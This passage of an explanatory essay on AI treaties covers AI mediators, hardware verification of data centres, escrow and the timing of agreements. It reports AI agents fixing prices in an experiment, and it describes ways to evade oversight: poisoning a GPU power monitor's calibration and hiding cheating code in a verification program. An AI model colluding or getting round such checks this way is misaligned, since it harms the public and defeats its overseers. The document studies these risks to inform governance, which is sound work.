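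Only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gains. Players who made their own decisions gained 21.6 percent more when others delegated, because the delegates proposed better trades. Yet 44 percent of participants liked the adviser best, and only 19 percent liked the delegate best. When people kept control, they often changed or ignored the AI's proposals and made the kinds of trades they would have made anyway.

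The results of the two experiments are compatible because the experiments involved different kinds of bargaining. Haggling over the price of a bicycle mostly divides a fixed sum, so a better agent takes more of it, while the chip game rewarded players for finding trades that created value. Negotiating an AI treaty would involve both kinds. But the chip game also suggests that negotiators must give up control to get most of the benefit, and heads of government would probably be even less willing to do that than people trading chips.

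### Checking without seeing the secrets

Companies and states often can't prove what they are doing without revealing something valuable. Anthropic removed a lot of evidence from METR's published assessment for this reason.

Forethought suggests an AI auditor for such cases. A company and its rival would hire the auditor together and agree on the questions. It would read all the company's records, ask for anything that seemed to be missing, and report its answers and how confident it was that it had seen everything. Both sides would receive the report, and the operator would then delete the records. The auditor could use the evidence that Anthropic withheld without passing it on. Forethought considers an auditor harder to build than a mediator, because it would have to be extremely reliable, and a dishonest company might use AI to forge its records.

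Cryptography might eventually reduce the need to trust an auditor. Assadi mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The United States can't easily prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, because the proof might show an enemy how to destroy them. A proof that revealed only the conclusion would solve this problem, though nobody knows how to build one for submarines. But Assadi thinks better technology could just as well make deception easier.

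Data centres may be easier to check, because chips and cables are physical objects. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a scheme with four steps:

1. Engineers put a device on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world. It overwrites the parts of each message where an operator could hide information, such as arbitrary numbers in the header, and evens out the timing.
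2. The device computes a hash of each message's contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change at all, but doesn't reveal them.
3. The inspectors receive only the hashes. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything they receive, so it can check that no secrets are leaking.
4. The operator stores the original messages. The inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching messages to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and compares the results.

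The inspectors don't need to check everything. If a share p of the records is false and they check k of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in 1,000, however much traffic there is. If the operator falsifies only one in 10,000, the chance falls to 27 percent, and the inspectors would need about 32,000 checks to raise it back to 96 percent.

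Neither side has to trust the other's chips. China can't accept giving inspectors access to confidential model weights, but these inspectors would see only hashes. China might still object to foreign equipment on its cables. The device is only a design so far, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It would catch an operator who sent out the results of forbidden work, but not one who kept them inside. Someone would also have to guard the building against hidden transmitters, and rerunning AI computations exactly is still an unsolved problem.

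Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a simpler check on real hardware, clamping a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recording 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the patterns of permitted work, such as answering users' requests, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, even when the training was disguised. When the chip switched between training and permitted work, the program caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours.

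An operator could still defeat the monitor during setup, when inspectors set the alarm threshold using 340 five-second recordings of permitted work. Kimpson found that adding 18 recordings of training, a minute and a half in all, raised the threshold so much that the monitor missed a training job running alongside permitted work. Ordinary training still set off the alarm more than 99 percent of the time, so inspectors who tested the monitor that way would think it worked. The experiment used a small model and did not test an operator who adapted to the monitor.

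Programmers showed in 2015 how easily someone can sabotage an inspection. That year the Underhanded C Contest, in which people write harmless-looking programs that secretly misbehave, set a problem with the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In the problem, two countries are dismantling warheads and share a program that compares each object with a real warhead. The program answers only yes or no, to protect the warhead's design. Contestants had to make it cheat without experts noticing when they read the code. Assadi recounts that the winning entry changed how much of the measurement the program compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have got credit for destroying fakes while keeping its real weapons.

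The trick might have failed in a language that lets people prove mathematically what a program does. But the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved, and one could exploit the misunderstanding.

Few of these tools are ready for a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and proofs of how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising on export controls, where checks would be useful immediately. One method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

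Limits on research would be harder to check than limits on chips, because a researcher can have a good idea anywhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods of checking. Many are old and depend on people, including whistleblowing, search warrants and spying.

### Making promises stick

Detecting a breach does little good if it has no consequences. The usual remedy in business is escrow, where a third party holds money that a party to the deal loses if it cheats. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and others that countries signing environmental treaties should deposit large sums in advance, since a country that has already broken a treaty may refuse to pay a fine.

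In the earlier game between two AI companies, each earned 10 if both slowed down, and one that raced alone could earn 12, so cheating gained it 2. Better verification reduces the deposit needed to cancel that gain, from 4 if inspectors catch half of all cheats to about 2.1 if they catch 96 percent. But a company that expects its rival to race gains 4 by racing too, so its deposit would need to be twice as large. And if the winner could expect lasting dominance over everyone else, even the largest deposit it could afford might not deter it.

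Someone also has to decide whether a party has broken the agreement. Forethought imagines AI arbitrators that read the contract, collect evidence from both sides, explain their decision and release the money, with people hearing any appeals. Today's models can do basic versions of most of this. They have trouble when the two sides submit conflicting evidence about events in the physical world, and nobody can yet prove that an AI arbitrator is neutral.

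States without a trusted arbitrator might jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement without further orders. But an enemy who helped design such a machine could hide malicious behavior in its code, as entrants in the Underhanded C Contest do in programs that look innocent. Agents that could read one another's code might not need such a machine, because each could cooperate only with agents whose code showed that they would cooperate too. Today's models are too opaque for that, but Assadi says future systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent so that others would trust them.

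### Why clever bargainers can still fail

Even if these tools worked, highly capable agents might still fail to reach a deal that both wanted. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites the Cuban missile crisis, in which both governments considered nuclear war a catastrophe and still came close to fighting one. It argues that greater intelligence wouldn't have guaranteed Kennedy and Khrushchev a way out, because some bargaining problems have no uniquely rational solution.

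Suppose two companies' agents need a common procedure for settling disputes. Each company gains 3 if both agents use the procedure it prefers, 2 if both use the other company's, and nothing if they differ. The agents choose at the same time. If each picks its own company's procedure 60 percent of the time, neither can do better by changing its odds. But they match only 48 percent of the time, and each company gains 1.2 on average, less than the 2 it would get if both agents used the other company's procedure.

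A mediator could solve this by tossing a coin and telling both agents the result, which would give each company 2.5 on average. This counts in favour of the tools. But the company with more customers may say that fairness requires weighting the coin towards it, and then the agents have to bargain over the odds.

Agents can also start from different assumptions about each other. One may think its threat is obviously credible while the other takes it for a bluff, and more reasoning won't necessarily resolve the disagreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that developers could avoid this problem by building one system jointly, or that a third party could sell a bargaining module so good that every developer adopts it, but it doesn't regard either outcome as assured.

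Some tools could make agreement harder. Oran Young observed that negotiators who don't know exactly which deals are possible have a reason to explore together, while those who do know tend to fight over how to divide the gains. An AI system that mapped every possible deal would make that kind of fight more likely. Forecasting tools would help two states that are both too confident of winning, but they could hurt when two states think they are evenly matched. If a forecast gave one of them a 90 percent chance of winning, that state would have a reason to refuse a rule it would otherwise have signed, unless the other could compensate it for signing.

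### Would wealth make compromise cheap?

In a 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the researcher Eric Drexler argues that AI could make people so much richer that fighting over shares would no longer be worth the risk. Suppose two parties each own half of everything, and each values every doubling of its wealth equally. If AI makes the total 1,000 times larger, an equal split doubles each party's wealth about ten times. A party that seized 90 percent would gain less than one additional doubling.

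If a failed attempt to seize 90 percent left that party no richer than it is today, trying would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 92 percent. If the total grew by just 50 percent, a 41 percent chance would be enough. Drexler thinks most people would care even less about the extra share than this calculation implies, because doubling an enormous fortune matters less to them than doubling an ordinary income.

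Drexler's argument requires the parties to foresee the whole expansion and treat it as a single decision. He accepts that if governments instead negotiated each 50 percent of growth as it arrived, they would face the tempting odds every time. Wealth also does little for someone who wants to rank above others or have power over them. And a party with 10 percent of a vast total might be rich but defenceless. Drexler believes unequal parties could still make themselves secure, but says the question needs more study. His argument is weakest in the cases that matter most here, because the leading AI companies and the two strongest states are competing partly for power and security.

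### Tools for cartels and coups

Tools that make agreement easier can also help people whose agreement would harm everyone else. Claude agents have already fixed prices in one of Anthropic's experiments. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help AI companies collude against the public or help a small group plan a coup. Plotters have always had to fear that one of them would talk, and a confidential auditor that could confirm each member's loyalty without revealing the plot would remove much of that fear.

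Making the tools less private would protect the public from plotters but expose ordinary users to surveillance. Forethought isn't sure how to resolve this tradeoff. Small groups already organise more easily than large ones, and they may also benefit from the tools sooner. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that parties could use commitment tools for extortion, by making threats they can't take back, or could lock in a choice before they know enough to choose well.

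Forethought still wants people to build these tools, though it calls the balance of harms and benefits an open question. It expects someone to build them anyway, thinks society may need them to get through the arrival of advanced AI safely, and hopes careful early projects can favour the safer versions. Its case is strongest for open tools that many people can use, such as mediators for public meetings, and weakest for secret ones.

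If the market decides, the tools will probably reach business before diplomacy. Companies will pay for faster negotiation, while governments adopt new technology more slowly and would need much more security. Some of the tools also use a lot of computing power, which favours the rich. A mediator is useless if the parties won't confide in it. A Chinese negotiator would have little reason to tell an American company's model China's real limits, and an American negotiator would be just as wary of a Chinese model. A mediator that both sides could inspect would help, but they would have to build it together.

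### When there is no deal to find

All these tools work only if some agreement would leave each party better off by its own standards. The two racing states could reach such an agreement, but if winning were worth 200 instead of 100, no payment could make both of them prefer the rule. A perfect mediator could show them this within minutes but could not change it.

A company that makes more money without rules has no reason to use a tool that would help it accept them. Trump's intention to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" also looks more like unwillingness to accept rules than a failure to find the right terms. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) concedes that very deep disagreements about values might remain even if all its proposed tools existed.

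The tools also can't bind anyone who stays out of the talks, such as people who alter open-weight models in private. Cankaya and colleagues' scheme doesn't cover undeclared computing power, since inspectors can't put a device on the cables of a data centre they don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats technical checks as only one part of an agreement, alongside the rules and an institution that can punish violations. Only governments can give such an institution its authority, and they must be willing to do so.

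## Is it better to agree now or to wait?

The value of trying to agree now is the same product that described a window: the chance of success, the chance of lasting and the quality of the terms. Suppose these are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, where a quality of 1 means ideal terms. Waiting is worth the chance that agreement is still possible later, w, times the chance that the parties then reach an agreement that holds, times its quality. If the last two figures are 0.5 and 0.9, waiting is better when

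w × 0.5 × 0.9 > 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or w > 0.13.

With these invented numbers, waiting is better even if the window has only a one-in-seven chance of staying open. But that result depends heavily on the assumption that a lasting agreement will be five times as likely later, 50 percent instead of 10. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| What waiting changes | Later chance of a lasting agreement | Later quality | Waiting is better if w exceeds |
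|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement gets easier and terms improve | 50% | 0.9 | 13% |
| Agreement gets easier | 50% | 0.6 | 20% |
| Terms improve | 10% | 0.9 | 67% |
| Terms improve but agreement gets harder | 5% | 0.9 | Never |

The prospect of better terms alone barely strengthens the case for waiting. The first two rows match the view of people who expect AI tools or a crisis to bring the parties together, and the last row matches the view of people who expect competition to drive them apart. The model leaves out harm that agents do before an agreement, which a late agreement can't undo. It also assumes that a bad agreement is worth little, when it could be worse than none.

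### How long to wait

In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive one rule for decisions as different as when an animal should mature and when a person should retire. It is best to wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and to act when the two rates are equal. The discount rate includes the risk of losing the reward before collecting it.

For an agreement, the reward is the chance of a lasting deal times its quality. Suppose this starts at 0.06 and rises by 0.04 a year. After t years it is growing at a rate of

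0.04 / (0.06 + 0.04t),

which is 67 percent a year at the start and 20 percent after three and a half years. If the risk of losing the window runs at 20 percent a year, the best time to agree is therefore in three and a half years. If the risk is 40 percent, the best time is in one year, though waiting that long raises the expected value only from 0.060 to 0.067. Above 67 percent, the parties should agree at once.

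If both rates stay constant and the reward grows faster than it is discounted, the rule recommends waiting for ever. Anyone who advises waiting should therefore be able to name something that will eventually end the wait. Tannira and Bettencourt also note that slow growth in a reward has the same effect on behaviour as heavy discounting. For example, two people may both want talks tomorrow, one because she thinks the opportunity will soon pass and the other because he thinks the terms will never get much better.

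The risk of losing the chance to agree may not stay constant over time. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that governments may be able to enforce a pause only while training a dangerous model takes enough chips for inspectors to notice. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling roughly threefold each year. If inspectors could detect a training run a tenth the size of today's smallest dangerous one, then at that rate dangerous runs would become too small to detect in about two years.

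The chance of agreement later could also rise sharply. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. But negotiators might then have much less time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Rating the quality of later terms at 0.9 assumes that people, or the AI systems advising them, can keep up with faster events.

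### Reasons not to hurry

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge argued that people learn a technology's effects only once it is hard to control. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, counts against early rules. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people at that stage don't know enough about the harms to justify such rules. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes both halves of the dilemma worse because it changes fast and its workings are opaque.

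Ignorance also affects who writes the rules. In the 1930s, the findings of one scientist, Kehoe, determined the official limit for safe exposure to lead. He was the leading authority on lead in the environment, but the limit was wrong. Collingridge worried about fields in which a few experts dominate and research funding is unevenly spread. AI is at risk of the same problem because many of the people who best understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries can be expected to capture their regulators, and warns that detailed rules may fix early assumptions in law.

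An early agreement could also preserve moral mistakes. Decolonisation, second-wave feminism and the wide acceptance of universal human rights all came after 1925. If the great powers had agreed on a set of values that year and had machines to enforce it, they might have prevented all three. Forethought adds that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without their elders' convictions, and might end if people can design their successors' values. This objection applies mainly to agreements on values, because a rule that companies must test their agents before release settles far fewer moral questions.

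The economic argument for waiting is option value, the value of being able to decide after learning more. Suppose a rule is equally likely to turn out well, with a value of 10, or badly, with a value of −8. Adopting it permanently now is worth 1 on average. Suppose instead that the parties wait a year, find out which it is, and adopt the rule only if it is good. If w is the probability that they can still agree by then, waiting is worth 5w on average, ignoring the year's lost benefits. Waiting is therefore better if w is above 20 percent.

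But suppose the parties could repeal a bad rule after a year, so that it cost them only 2. Adopting the rule now would then be worth 4, and waiting would be better only if w were above 80 percent. Most of the option value in this example comes from the assumption that the rule is permanent.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms should adopt AI, similarly concludes that small trials let a firm learn while keeping its later choice open. It also repeats a caution from earlier research that a choice counts as an option only if there is a credible right to make it later and a limit to the losses from waiting. A firm that puts off buying software can usually buy it next year, but states have no guarantee of a second chance to agree on AI, and their losses from waiting have no obvious limit.

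Harm can also be permanent. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) applies the same reasoning to climate policy. Waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action. People are learning quickly about AI, but AI is also changing quickly, so the comparison doesn't show whether it is better to agree now or to wait.

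### Rules that came too soon or too late

Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, tests Collingridge's dilemma against several decades of regulation. When legislators tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research, for example, they drew fixed boundaries around techniques that were still changing, and researchers easily got around the rules as the science advanced. Parson thinks this is a danger wherever one name covers many different activities, and gives AI as one example.

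Air pollution shows the harm that delay can do. By the time scientists traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, millions of dirty cars were already on the road. Parson cites estimates that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 Americans in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, with the fall attributed to tighter controls. On those figures, delaying the controls by a year would mean roughly 10,000 more deaths.

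Regulators eventually brought much of this pollution under control, and Parson considers the dilemma real but less crippling than its starkest versions suggest. But regulating late works only if the damage builds gradually and nothing collapses first. It is also harder with open-weight models, because nobody can recall them and they aren't bound to be replaced the way old cars are.

Genetic engineering researchers took a middle path. When biologists first learned to combine DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, some feared that a modified organism might escape and spread catastrophically. Researchers paused the experiments, assessed the risk and resumed under stricter laboratory rules. The feared disaster never came, though Parson acknowledges that this may have been luck. The pause was relatively easy to arrange because the researchers were a small group who knew one another and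 depended on public funding, whereas AI companies compete for customers and spend far more of their own money.

Parson concludes that if people must regulate before they understand a risk, they should be able to tighten, loosen or redirect the rules later. Collingridge himself proposed a similar remedy rather than waiting. He wanted people to keep several options open, move in small steps and prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily.

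### Trying more than once

So far the comparison has assumed that the parties get one attempt. Suppose they can try again, and that w is 30 percent. Waiting alone is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.135. An attempt now is worth 0.06 and has a 10 percent chance of producing a lasting agreement. In the other 90 percent of cases the parties are free to try later. Trying now and again later if necessary is therefore worth

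0.06 + 0.9 × 0.135 ≈ 0.18.

The early attempt is a mistake only if its failure would reduce the value of the later one by more than about 38 percent. That could happen if one side cheated and the other never trusted it again, or if companies used a weak early agreement as an excuse to resist a better one. But failure can teach negotiators what the other side will accept. The collapse of the Baruch Plan didn't prevent the partial test ban 17 years later.

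For most values of w, then, the parties should try to agree early unless they have a specific reason to think that failure would damage later talks. Deciding what to ask for is harder, because a permanent treaty and a one-year trial carry very different risks.

### Agreeing only on what can't wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that people can leave a problem to future AI if that AI will arrive before the problem does and no useful opportunity will close in the meantime. Searching for new drugs now, for example, may have little lasting value if AI will soon do it much faster. But new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, however clever the advisers, and the politicians in office at a critical moment may be chosen years earlier.

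The same paper suggests an agreement, perhaps a temporary one, not to send probes to settle other star systems. Whoever left first might gain a permanent lead, and a ban would give everyone time to decide how to share those systems. Since nobody can send such a probe yet, signatories would give up almost nothing. The closest equivalent for AI agents is a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves. It would prevent something that people couldn't reverse and leave most other questions open.

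Parties can also agree now on what they will do later, so signing early doesn't require them to slow down early. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a plan published by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

It is less clear when they should slow down. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that extra time is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when the risks are higher and smarter AI can help with safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares ten versions of a model and finds that moving computing power into safety research early lowers risk most consistently. In that model, delaying late is worthwhile if safety research becomes more productive as AI or computing power improves, or if the danger continues after the period of rapid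 progress. Researchers could measure whether safety research is becoming more productive as they go, so an agreement could make the timing of a slowdown depend on the results.

A commitment can also depend on what a rival does. The AI Futures Project proposes starting with an American pause on improving the most advanced models until the government can enforce rules under which training may resume. It prefers rules that would cap the risk each company may take. The cap would start at whatever level the United States could achieve alone, then become stricter if China adopted similar rules or looser if China sped up. A rule like this doesn't need a treaty to begin, and it gives China a reason to join.

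In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib expects China to reject any deal that keeps it in second place for good, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. A pause with a fixed end date might be easier for China to accept, since it would leave the final ranking open.

### A pause with a clock

Gan explains why a pause may need an end date. In the model, China is six months behind the United States and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work during a joint pause. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so China would need only 8.6 months if it started cheating after one year and 5.7 months if it started after two, even though the visible gap between the countries would be unchanged.

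The less time a cheat needs, the more monitoring it takes to deter one. If a cheat needs T months to catch up, inspectors must be able to discover cheating at an average rate of at least 0.383/T times a month, where 0.383 reflects how tempting it is to cheat. Each country gains enough from the pause to pay for a rate of up to 0.0556. The agreement can therefore last only while

0.383/T ≤ 0.0556, or T ≥ 6.9 months.

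That condition fails after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost rules it out from the start. If the United States needed two months to restart its own work after discovering a breach, the agreement would last only 10.9 months.

Gan chose the countries' gains and costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. More generally, an agreement can become harder to keep even if nobody breaks it. An end date helps because a country that needs eight months to catch up gains little by cheating when the pause has six months left. A shorter pause may therefore hold when a longer one would not.

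The model also supports building verification first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that states' ability to check one another can determine whether an agreement is politically possible. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that a trusted system of checks could be one of the most important ways to reduce the risks. Forethought points out that people can often speed up a useful technology without permission, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require consensus. Better checks make agreement easier now and later, so people can work on them without first settling how long agreement will remain possible.

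Diplomacy in 2026 has been similarly modest. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but cooperation on AI's worst risks was possible. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that some experts valued the summit's small steps because working groups could stop problems from escalating.

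### When temporary rules harden or lapse

Temporary rules sometimes become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

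Other rules end on a date set in advance. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004. New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed a single extension of up to five years. The two countries used it in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

Four well-known cases can't show how often temporary rules lapse or become permanent, but they suggest what affects the outcome. Government agencies used the surveillance powers and wanted to keep them. The weapons ban had well-organised opponents, while its benefits were spread thinly across the public. A majority of members could extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty for everyone, whereas either party to New START could have blocked its extension. On this evidence, a temporary limit on AI agents is more likely to lapse than to become permanent,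 because the companies it restrains would be well organised and either great power could refuse to renew it. A temporary exemption for those companies would be more likely to become permanent.

Frequent renewal also gives an agreement more chances to lapse. If an agreement comes up for renewal every two years and has an 80 percent chance of being renewed each time, it has a 41 percent chance of lasting ten years. A permanent agreement with a 5 percent yearly risk of collapse has a 60 percent chance. Short terms may still suit parties who trust each other very little. At the September summit, for example, the United States and China extended their trade truce by two months.

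Much depends on what happens to an agreement if the parties do nothing. New START's provisions for inspections and data exchange, which Russia had suspended in 2023, ended together with its limits on weapons. An agreement on AI agents could instead let limits on what agents may do expire unless the parties renewed them, but continue inspections and incident reports until a party formally withdrew. If the limits lapsed, each side could still see what the other was doing while they negotiated new ones.
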